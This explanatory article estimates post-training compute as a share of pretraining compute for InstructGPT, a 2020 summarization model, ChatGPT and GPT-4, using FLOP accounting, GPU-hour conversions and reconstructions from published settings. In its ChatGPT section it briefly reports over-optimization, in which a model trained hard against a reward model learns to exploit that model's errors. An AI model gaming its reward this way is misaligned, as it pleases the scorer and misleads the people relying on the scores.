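# How little compute post-training used before reasoning models

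## The stages of training and how their compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all later training, and it shapes how the model answers, including whether it follows instructions, what tone it takes and, in recent systems, how long it reasons before answering. Researchers measure the compute used in both stages in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computer carries out.

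The post-training share is a model's post-training compute as a percentage of its pretraining compute. OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in January 2022, and released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. For models released between the two, estimates generally put the post-training share at about one percent. That figure is the baseline for any claim about how fast reinforcement learning has grown since, but it is only partly based on measurements.

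### One prompt from stage to stage

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, gives an example of a model failing to follow an instruction after pretraining alone. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a sensible prediction, because a line like that on a web page may well come from a list of exercises, in which case another exercise would most likely follow.

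Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer prompts. A person writes a good answer to the moon-landing prompt, and the model trains on the pair. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining and SFT minimize the same loss on different data. Developers commonly leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not prompts, but the model still has to process those tokens, which uses compute.

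Good demonstrations take time to write, and people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. So the fine-tuned model writes several answers about the moon landing, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, trains on many such rankings until it can predict which of two new answers people would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, used demonstrations first and rankings second.

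The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model generates a new answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. An episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score.

Two additions to this loop affect how much compute it uses. First, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning usually processes each answer too. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the two, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's. The penalty is there because a model that drifts too far can produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. Second, OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into RLHF so that the model would keep its general abilities. PPO with this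 pretraining mix is called PPO-ptx.

Reasoning models mostly learn from verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a software test instead of a reward model. This method doesn't work for a task like explaining the moon landing, because there is no such check for whether an explanation is good.

### What one token costs

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass, in which a model with N parameters processes or generates a token, therefore takes about 2N FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that every layer then needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size: one for the derivative with respect to its weights, and one for the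 derivative with respect to its inputs, which the layers before it need. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, and training takes about 6N in total, in both pretraining and SFT.

A token of reinforcement learning takes more compute than a pretraining token because the system processes it more than once. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) counts 2N for generating the token and 6N for training on it, which gives 8N, or 10N if a frozen reference copy also scores it. These totals are 4/3 and 5/3 of the compute for a pretraining token. The forward pass is counted twice because one piece of software generates the answer and another processes it again to update the model, as *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains.

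Recent papers largely agree on this count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 10N with a reference model and 8N without one, and Song and colleagues use 8N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also arrives at 10N, but allows for 12N when a separate forward pass recomputes the probabilities the model assigned to its answer while generating it.

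The 8N rule assumes that the model trains once on every token it generates, but it may train on them more or less often. PPO may go over the same batch of answers several times, and each further pass adds 6N per token. In the agent experiment in *Divergent Paths* (2026), by contrast, generation took 89% of the FLOP and training 11%. At 2N and 6N per token, those percentages imply that the system processed about 24 tokens during generation for each token it trained on, so the 8N rule would have overstated the compute more than threefold. Counting the tokens processed in generation and in training separately, as *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does, avoids both errors.

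RLHF also uses compute to score answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) counts a learned reward model at its own parameter count for every token it reads, whereas a rule-based check uses almost no compute. A reward model a tenth of the size of the main model adds only 0.2N, a negligible amount, but one of equal size adds 2N. PPO typically also trains a value model, which predicts the score an unfinished answer will get. A value model of equal size would add roughly 8N (2N to make its predictions and 6N to learn from them). With both models at equal size, the total would be about 20N, twice the usual figure. For preference-trained models, the 10N rule is therefore a good estimate if the reward and value models are small and a lower bound if they are large.

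In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so most parameters aren't used for that token. Shen and colleagues therefore define N as the number of active parameters, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, also counts only the active experts. This choice doesn't affect the post-training share unless someone counts active parameters for one stage and all parameters for the other. Both stages train the same model, so N cancels, and the share reduces to a ratio of token counts multiplied by 4/3 or 5/3.

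All these figures are approximate. Song and colleagues list what theirs omit, including the extra compute for attention over long texts, padding, evaluation, answers generated but never used, and work lost when a run restarts. Several of these add proportionally more compute to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, so the rule probably understates post-training's share a little.

### A small example

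A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters (N) is pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer then runs 100,000 episodes of RLHF at 1,000 tokens each, including the prompt, using a reference copy of the model and a separate reward model whose compute is small enough to ignore. That is 100 million tokens at 10N FLOP per token, or 10^19 FLOP, about 0.017% of the pretraining compute. Without the reference copy, it would be 0.013%. SFT on 10,000 demonstrations of the same length would add another 0.001%.

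The invented run is small but plausible. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* reports a reinforcement learning stage of 50 steps, with 51,200 answers averaging 4,200 tokens, that used 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The SFT before it used twice as much compute. The developer would need 6 million episodes to bring the invented model's share up to 1%.

Large totals often appear in petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI used for InstructGPT. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The table gives the example in three units. Its GPU-hours assume the chip and utilization rates explained below.

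| Stage | Tokens | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | GPU-hours | Share of pretraining FLOP | Share of pretraining GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 694 | 67,400 | – | – |
| RLHF, 100,000 episodes | 100 million | 1 × 10^19 | 0.12 | 22 | 0.017% | 0.033% |
| RLHF, 6 million episodes | 6 billion | 6 × 10^20 | 6.9 | 1,350 | 1% | 2% |

### From FLOP to GPU-hours

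The last two columns differ because a GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, however much useful arithmetic it does in that time. Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, convert one unit into the other in the standard way:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

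They assume that the H800, an Nvidia chip, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. They assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and SFT but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because so much of it is generation.

Generation is slow because the model must produce each token before it can start the next. At every step, the chip fetches the parameters from memory again and does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate. In training, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each parameter many times per fetch. Generation also leaves part of the hardware idle when the short answers are finished and a few long ones are still running.

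*RollPacker* (2025) reports that, for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800 chips, generation took about 70% of the time of each training step and the update 21–23%. By the 8N rule, generation is only a quarter of the FLOP. This implies that the chips did useful arithmetic roughly a tenth as fast while generating as while updating. *EfficientRollout* (2026) likewise puts generation at nearly 70% of the time. *JigsawRL* (2026) adds that generation is also slow because chips stand idle while a model waits for an outside tool to respond.

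These measurements are of reasoning models and agents, whose answers can run to many thousands of tokens. RLHF in 2022 and 2023 mostly generated short replies, so it probably lost less time to stragglers. It still generated them token by token, and the memory problem fully applied.

At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges, 25% for pretraining and 12.5% for reinforcement learning, each FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. A 1% share of FLOP therefore becomes 2% in GPU-hours, as in the table. The ranges are wide enough that the same run could come out as high as 7% (at 35% for pretraining and 5% for reinforcement learning) or as low as 0.75% (at 15% and 20%). The article's appendix gives a range of 1–10% for reinforcement learning, which does not match the main text and would raise the midpoint estimate to about 4.5%.

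Utilization can be very low. Shen and colleagues mention that 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200. By the 10N rule, utilization would be only about 1% even if every answer had reached the 3,072-token limit. A model that small cannot use such a chip fully, so this extreme case does not indicate the utilization of large runs.

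When a developer instead publishes only chip time, an outsider has to multiply by an assumed utilization to get FLOP, and any error in that assumption carries into the estimate. Shen and colleagues prefer FLOP for comparing stages because running time depends on software quality as well as on the method. Someone who pays for the chips will care more about GPU-hours. If every chip-hour costs the same, a stage's share of the dollar cost equals its share of GPU-hours.

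### Dividing by pretraining or by the total

The post-training share also depends on whether post-training compute is divided by pretraining compute or by the total of the two. If post-training is a fraction s of pretraining, it is s/(1 + s) of the total. The difference is negligible at 1%, since 1% of pretraining is 0.99% of the total, but it grows as s rises. A developer who uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining has a share of 100% by the first measure and 50% by the second. Only the first measure can reach 100% or more. "Half the compute went to post-training" could therefore mean that post-training used as much compute as pretraining, or that it used half as much.

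The boundaries between stages are also a matter of choice. Many developers now add a midtraining stage, which keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but uses a smaller, curated body of text. Counting midtraining as post-training rather than pretraining raises post-training's share of compute. Most published figures also cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They leave out the earlier experiments and discarded attempts, which Denain and Wu estimate take most of a developer's research compute.

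## InstructGPT, 2022: the figure that was measured

InstructGPT is the firmest evidence behind the one percent estimate, because its developer published the compute used for both pretraining and post-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. SFT therefore used 0.13% of the pretraining compute, PPO-ptx used 1.65%, and the two together used about 1.8%.

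Even the 3,640 was calculated, not measured directly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) multiplied 6 FLOP by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. They left out attention, which they put at typically less than 10% of the total. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain how they got 4.9 and 60, but both numbers are close to what the same formula gives. "Measured" here means that the people who ran the training, and knew its size and length, reported the result.

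In its announcement, OpenAI rounded the result to "less than 2% of the compute and data" used for pretraining, and gave this as a reason to think the procedure could teach the model little that was new. According to a footnote, the models OpenAI served to customers were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method. The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days therefore applies to the research model, and the commercial versions may have taken more or less compute.

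Adding 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days also combines compute from two separate models. The 4.9 was used to train an SFT model that served mainly as a baseline. PPO-ptx started from a different SFT run, which went through the demonstrations twice instead of 16 times, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. By the 6N rule, that run would have taken about 0.7 petaflop/s-days. The total from GPT-3 to InstructGPT is then about 61, or 1.7% of pretraining compute, unless the 60 already includes that run.

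Neither figure includes experiments. Ouyang and colleagues write only that data collection and all training runs, including experimental ones, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost. They also report trying five learning rates for SFT of the largest model and two for PPO. If all of these runs had gone to full length, they would have used about 145 petaflop/s-days in total, or 4% of pretraining compute.

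### The contractors, the prompts and the reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They produced two of the three datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | mostly contractors | a written answer to each |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | mostly customers | a ranking of four to nine answers to each |
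| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | customers only | nothing, since the reward model gives the scores |

These datasets are small by pretraining standards. An SFT example averaged about 450 tokens, nearly all of them in the prompt, so the demonstrations came to less than 6 million tokens, compared with the 300 billion used to train GPT-3. OpenAI reused the data, training the SFT baseline on every demonstration 16 times and having the model answer each prompt about eight times over 256,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

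The reward model had 6 billion parameters, regardless of the size of the model being trained. Ouyang and colleagues say they didn't use a 175-billion-parameter reward model because its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model, and because reward and value models of that size would have greatly increased the compute for PPO. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward model led to equally strong results.

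By the counting rules in the previous section, the 6-billion-parameter reward and value models added at most about 0.4 petaflop/s-days to the largest run. At 175 billion parameters each, they would have added almost 11 and doubled the compute for reinforcement learning.

The compute attributed to InstructGPT also excludes pretraining for the reward model, which started from a pretrained GPT-3 model of its own size. Brown and colleagues reported that pretraining their 6.7-billion-parameter model took 139 petaflop/s-days, more than twice the compute of PPO-ptx. OpenAI already had that model, so using it required no further pretraining. A developer starting with only the large model would have had to train or borrow a smaller one.

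### Rebuilding the 60 petaflop/s-days

Ouyang and colleagues give no breakdown of the 60, but their appendix lists enough settings to reconstruct one. The table below is a reconstruction, not OpenAI's own accounting. It uses 6N FLOP per token for SFT and the pretraining mix, and 8N to 10N for reinforcement learning. It also assumes every example fills the model's context window, the 2,048 tokens it can process at once.

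| Part of the training | Examples × tokens | Total tokens | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 12,725 prompts × 16 epochs × 2,048 | 0.42 billion | 5.1 (reported: 4.9) | 0.14% |
| PPO-ptx: pretraining mix | 8 × 256,000 × 2,048 | 4.2 billion | 51 | 1.4% |
| PPO-ptx: reinforcement learning | 256,000 × 2,048 | 0.52 billion | 8.5–11 | 0.2–0.3% |
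| PPO-ptx: both parts | | 4.7 billion | 59–62 (reported: 60) | 1.6–1.7% |

For each episode of reinforcement learning, the model also trained on eight examples of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Those examples account for about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, so about 85% of the 1.65% figure was continued pretraining. The reinforcement learning itself took at most about 0.3% of the pretraining compute.

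The assumption that windows were full is well supported for the pretraining mix. The mix came from the same data Brown and colleagues used, and they always packed short documents together to fill all 2,048 tokens.

The SFT examples averaged only about 450 tokens, so they didn't fill the context window as assumed. At that length, the run would have taken 1.1 petaflop/s-days. The reported figure is 4.9, probably because OpenAI padded short examples to the full window or calculated the compute as if it had.

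In reinforcement learning, prompts and answers could each run to about 1,000 tokens, but the average prompt had only 166. Even if every answer had reached the limit, the actual text in the episodes would have accounted for only about 6 petaflop/s-days. If answers averaged 100 tokens (a guess, though somewhat longer than the average demonstration), the figure falls to 1.4 petaflop/s-days, or 0.04% of pretraining compute. The 0.3% is an upper bound, and the model may have learned its new behavior with far less compute.

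By the same reconstruction, OpenAI's "less than 2%" can apply to data as well as compute. All the training in the table adds up to about 5.1 billion tokens, or 1.7% of GPT-3's 300 billion. Without the pretraining mix, the share would be 0.3%. OpenAI correctly described the mix as a small fraction of GPT-3's original data (1.4%), but it made up nearly nine-tenths of the tokens in the PPO-ptx run.

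The ratio of eight to one was a compromise. Ouyang and colleagues found that with a ratio of four, the model often got worse at predicting ordinary text during training. A ratio of 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long. By the same arithmetic, with the same number of reinforcement learning episodes, a ratio of four would have brought the total to about 35 petaflop/s-days, or 1% of pretraining, and a ratio of 32 to about 213, or 5.9%.

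It is unknown how the GPU-hours were divided between reinforcement learning and the mix. Ouyang and colleagues report that the mix doubled the training time, but they don't give the size of the model they timed. If the figure holds for the largest model, reinforcement learning took as long as the mix with about a fifth of the FLOP, which would fit how slowly chips generate text. For the 1.3-billion-parameter version, the much larger reward and value models alone would have made reinforcement learning use about as much compute as the mix, so the mix would have doubled the training time even if generation had been fast.

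### What the pretraining mix repaired

OpenAI added the mix because training only on customers' tasks had made the first RLHF models better at those tasks but worse at some standard tests. The paper and the announcement both call this loss an alignment tax. The worry was that developers would have a reason not to make a model more helpful if doing so also made it less capable.

The table shows the effect on the 175-billion-parameter model in tests where the prompt included a few worked examples. Higher is better throughout.

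| Test | GPT-3 | PPO without the mix | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1 score) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers in a passage, F1 score) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation, % correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation, and it scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It recovered less of the loss when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2.

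Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which would have taken less compute because it needs no extra training text. They raised the penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to as much as 100 times its usual strength, but the performance losses remained and the reward fell considerably.

Adding the mix made no large difference to how often contractors preferred the model's answers. The gain in human preference therefore came from SFT and from reinforcement learning that took at most 0.3% of the pretraining compute. The rest of the 1.65%, or 1.4% of the pretraining compute, went mainly toward keeping what the model had learned in pretraining.

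### What the compute bought

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons on customers' prompts, with a margin of error of 3 points. GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with examples of good answers, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

Labelers also preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Brown and colleagues put the pretraining compute of their 1.3-billion-parameter model at 27.5 petaflop/s-days, about 1/130 of the figure for the 175-billion-parameter model. By the method used above, PPO-ptx would have added at most 0.8 petaflop/s-days. Post-training would then make up about 3% of the small model's compute, a higher share than for the large model, because the reward and value models were no smaller.

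From this, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, at that time, more cost-effective than training larger ones. They limited the claim to the mix of language tasks their customers submitted. That limit is important because about 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where the quality of a response depends heavily on following the request and striking the right tone. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, which most academic tests of the time measured.

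The large GPT-3 still scored much higher than the small InstructGPT on the academic tests. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 69.8 on SQuADv2, compared with 58.3 for the small InstructGPT, and 79.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 55.9%. RLHF had made the small model much better at doing what people asked, but had not given it the abilities of a model 100 times its size.

Customers had written most of the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which may have favored it in the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. They also hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. However, both groups came from the same two hiring channels, so their agreement is weak evidence of what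 other people would prefer.

The conclusion about cost-effectiveness also concerned a small initial amount of RLHF. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model beyond 256,000 episodes did not help, so a developer could not have kept getting the same improvement from each additional unit of compute.

Another experiment suggests that the kind of task in the training data mattered more than the number of examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Each model was trained on 896,000 examples, more than four times as many as the SFT baseline, counting repeats. Both still did slightly worse than that baseline on customers' prompts, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%.

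### An earlier case: summarization in 2020

OpenAI had used nearly the same method two years earlier on a narrower task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. As with InstructGPT, a smaller model trained with human feedback did better than a larger one trained without it. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training.

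Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and they list this among the limitations of their work. They don't name the chip, so this figure alone can't be converted to FLOPs. Their appendix makes an estimate possible, though it too is a reconstruction.

The model went through 1 million episodes. OpenAI padded each post to 512 tokens, so with the summary an episode had up to 560. The reward model, the value model and the frozen reference copy were all the same size as the main model, and PPO went over each batch four times instead of once. The cost per token was therefore:

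- 26N for the main model, which is 2N to generate and 4 × 6N to train
- 26N for the value model, which is 2N to predict and 4 × 6N to train
- 2N each for the reward model and the reference copy

That makes 56N per token, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days for the run. Pretraining on 200 to 300 billion tokens, the range Stiennon and colleagues give, would have taken 93 to 140 petaflop/s-days. Reinforcement learning took roughly 1.7–2.6% of the pretraining compute, at least six times its share in InstructGPT.

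The two runs processed about the same number of tokens, 560 million and at most 524 million. Nearly all the difference comes from the compute used per token, 56N against about 10N. By 2022 OpenAI had reduced compute per token by using proportionally much smaller reward and value models and making a single pass over each batch. It then used several times that reduced amount on the pretraining mix.

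The GPU-days provide a rough check on the estimate. If the chips were Nvidia V100s, which were common in data centers at the time and had a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, utilization would have been about 6%. That is low but within the 5–20% that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning. If pretraining ran on the same chips at 25% utilization, the share would be between 7% and 11% of the GPU-hours, compared with about 2% of the FLOP.

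## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023: estimates without disclosure

OpenAI never published a post-training compute figure for ChatGPT or GPT-4. Estimates of about one percent for their post-training share are inferences, based partly on InstructGPT's 1.8% and partly on general remarks by people in the industry.

### What OpenAI disclosed

When it released ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI (2022) described the training in two short paragraphs. It had used the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues. To train the reward model, it picked messages at random from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each, and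 had the trainers rank them. It then applied PPO and went through "several iterations of this process."

The compute used for several iterations depends on how OpenAI ran them. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe a further round as collecting rankings of the current best model's answers, then training a new reward model and a new main model. If each new main model started from the pretrained one, only the last round counts toward the final training run. If each continued from the previous one, the rounds add up, and three rounds the size of PPO-ptx would use about 5% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

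OpenAI also didn't disclose the size or pretraining compute of the model ChatGPT started from, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) repeated OpenAI's description of the series as trained on text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021, and wrote that ChatGPT was based on text-davinci-003, one of the models in the series. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, described it differently to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, in May 2024. He mentioned another instruction-following model, probably text-davinci-003, that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released a little before ChatGPT, and he described it as a separate model with different strengths. If ChatGPT was instead built on that model, its post-training compute would also include the compute used for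 that model's RLHF.

OpenAI disclosed even less about GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the company pretrained the model to predict the next token and then fine-tuned it with RLHF. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and other details of its training method. One chart plots prediction error against training compute for GPT-4 and smaller test models, but it shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can't work out the absolute amount for any model.

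Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that OpenAI made the first fine-tuned versions of the model with everything it had built for the instruction-following models. Those versions were occasionally amazing but unreliable, and OpenAI later combined the instruction data with the chat data. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, which left about seven months for post-training.

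The method stayed broadly the same from InstructGPT to GPT-4. By May 2023 it was common enough for Karpathy (2023) to present pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning as "an emerging recipe" for such assistants in *State of GPT*, a talk at a Microsoft conference.

### Where the one percent comes from

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) states the ratio most plainly. Epoch AI writes that until around September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, which makes post-training about 1% of the total. This counts only the final training run. Epoch AI gives no source or calculation for the ratio, so a reader cannot tell whether it comes from InstructGPT, other developers' published figures, or conversations with those developers' employees.

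The same article estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5, a large model of February 2025 that was not a reasoning model, and $2 million on post-training it. OpenAI published neither number. Epoch AI explains in a note that it expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that it estimates cost around $500 million, but it doesn't explain the $2 million. That figure is exactly 1% of $200 million, so it most likely comes from applying the 100-to-1 ratio to a guess, in which case it isn't further evidence for the ratio.

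The $200 million figure is at least plausible. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It also estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that price per FLOP, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $130 million. The post-training figure can't be checked this way. The illustration also assumes that cost is proportional to compute. If reinforcement learning ran at half the utilization of pretraining, 1% of the FLOP would cost $4 million, not $2 million.

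Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding and leading Anthropic, also suggests that post-training used little compute, though he gives no number. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he writes that from 2020 to 2023 companies mainly scaled up pretraining on internet text, "with a tiny bit of other training on top." In a footnote, he refers to the "tiny amount of RL training typical of models before the reasoning paradigm shift."

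Amodei knows Anthropic's figures directly, but he had left OpenAI before it trained InstructGPT. Epoch AI similarly interprets his remarks on spending for reasoning models as guesses about other companies, informed by Anthropic's data. "Tiny" could also mean 0.1% or 2%. His account is good evidence that post-training was small across the industry, but it gives little support for any particular percentage.

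### How many episodes one percent would buy

One way to test the figure for GPT-4 is to calculate how much RLHF could have been done with one percent of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate, based on much less information than it has for most models, and leaves the column for fine-tuning compute blank. If nearly all of the total was pretraining, one percent is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

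The calculation also needs the number of active parameters. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them for each token. Details of its report leaked on Twitter. The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*, lists 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two used at a time, and training on about 13 trillion tokens. The leaked details also included roughly 55 billion parameters shared by all tokens. Two experts plus the shared parameters add up to about 277 billion active parameters. OpenAI has confirmed none of these numbers.

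By the 6N rule, training GPT-4's reported 277 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI reached nearly the same total from the hardware and the length of the run. But OpenAI didn't disclose the hardware either, so Epoch AI had to rely on outside reports, possibly the same ones that gave the parameter and token counts.

A 1,000-token episode at 10N FLOP per token takes 10 × 277 billion × 1,000, or about 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP. At that rate, 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 76 million episodes, roughly 300 times InstructGPT's 256,000. The table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions.

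| Assumption | FLOP per episode | Episodes that use 1% of pretraining FLOP | Multiple of InstructGPT's 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2.8 × 10^15 | 76 million | 300 |
| Pretraining compute at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval | 2.8 × 10^15 | 30 million | 120 |
| Pretraining compute at the top of the interval | 2.8 × 10^15 | 159 million | 620 |
| Reward and value models as large as GPT-4 (20N) | 5.5 × 10^15 | 38 million | 150 |
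| InstructGPT's pretraining mix added to each episode | 3.0 × 10^16 | 7 million | 27 |

Even if all 1.8 trillion parameters reported in the leak were active, 1% of GPT-4's training compute would still be enough for about 12 million episodes.

The pretraining mix affects the estimate most. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company kept InstructGPT's ratio of eight to one, but if it did, the mix would again have used most of the compute. With that ratio and the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the estimate falls to 2.7 million episodes, still more than ten times InstructGPT's number.

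The same arithmetic weakens the argument that post-training's share of compute stayed about the same because the method did. Had OpenAI applied the InstructGPT recipe to GPT-4 with the same number of episodes and the same mix, it would have used about 0.04% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The recipe took 1.65% for GPT-3 because GPT-3 was pretrained on only 300 billion tokens, and GPT-4 was reportedly pretrained on 43 times as many. To reach 1% for GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to enlarge the recipe about 25-fold.

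OpenAI may have used 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning on GPT-4, and seven months would have been ample time. Epoch AI's table lists 25,000 A100 chips for GPT-4, each with a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 12.5% utilization, the middle of Denain and Wu's range for reinforcement learning, those chips would perform that much computation in about two and a half days. At InstructGPT's rate of about eight episodes per prompt, 76 million episodes would need 9.5 million prompts, a large but plausible number for a company with a popular chatbot.

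A better reason to doubt that OpenAI ran so many episodes is that they might not have helped. The smallest InstructGPT model had stopped improving by 256,000 episodes. In the ChatGPT announcement, OpenAI attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers' preference for long answers and partly to over-optimization, in which a model trained too hard against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. More episodes against the same reward model would have made over-optimization worse. Reinforcement learning alone therefore probably took well under 1% of the pretraining compute for the GPT-4 of March 2023, though the evidence is too limited to say how far under.

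### What could have raised the share

If the estimate is too low, the most likely reason is repeated rounds, which OpenAI says it used for ChatGPT. But it would take about 300 rounds the size of InstructGPT's to reach 76 million episodes, or 27 with the pretraining mix. A handful of rounds would not be enough unless each was much larger. Longer conversations would help make each round larger, because a chatbot has to process the earlier turns of a dialogue along with its new answer. At 4,000 tokens per episode, the central case falls to 19 million episodes.

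Discarded runs could add much more. A team that tries twenty versions of post-training and releases one has used about twenty times the compute of the final run. Epoch AI raises this possibility for reasoning models, whose developers may need many parallel experiments to find which problems and reward models work. A fair comparison with pretraining would also have to count the experiments behind pretraining, and OpenAI disclosed neither set of experiments.

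Estimates of post-training compute also have to account for synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP, so GPT-4 could have written about 380 billion tokens for 1% of its pretraining compute. That is far more than any known fine-tuning dataset of the time, which suggests that generating synthetic data for GPT-4 itself would have added little compute. When a large model writes data for a smaller one, Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should also include the compute used to train the larger one, and leaves the question open. If it should, the figures for later and smaller models could change by far more than 1%.

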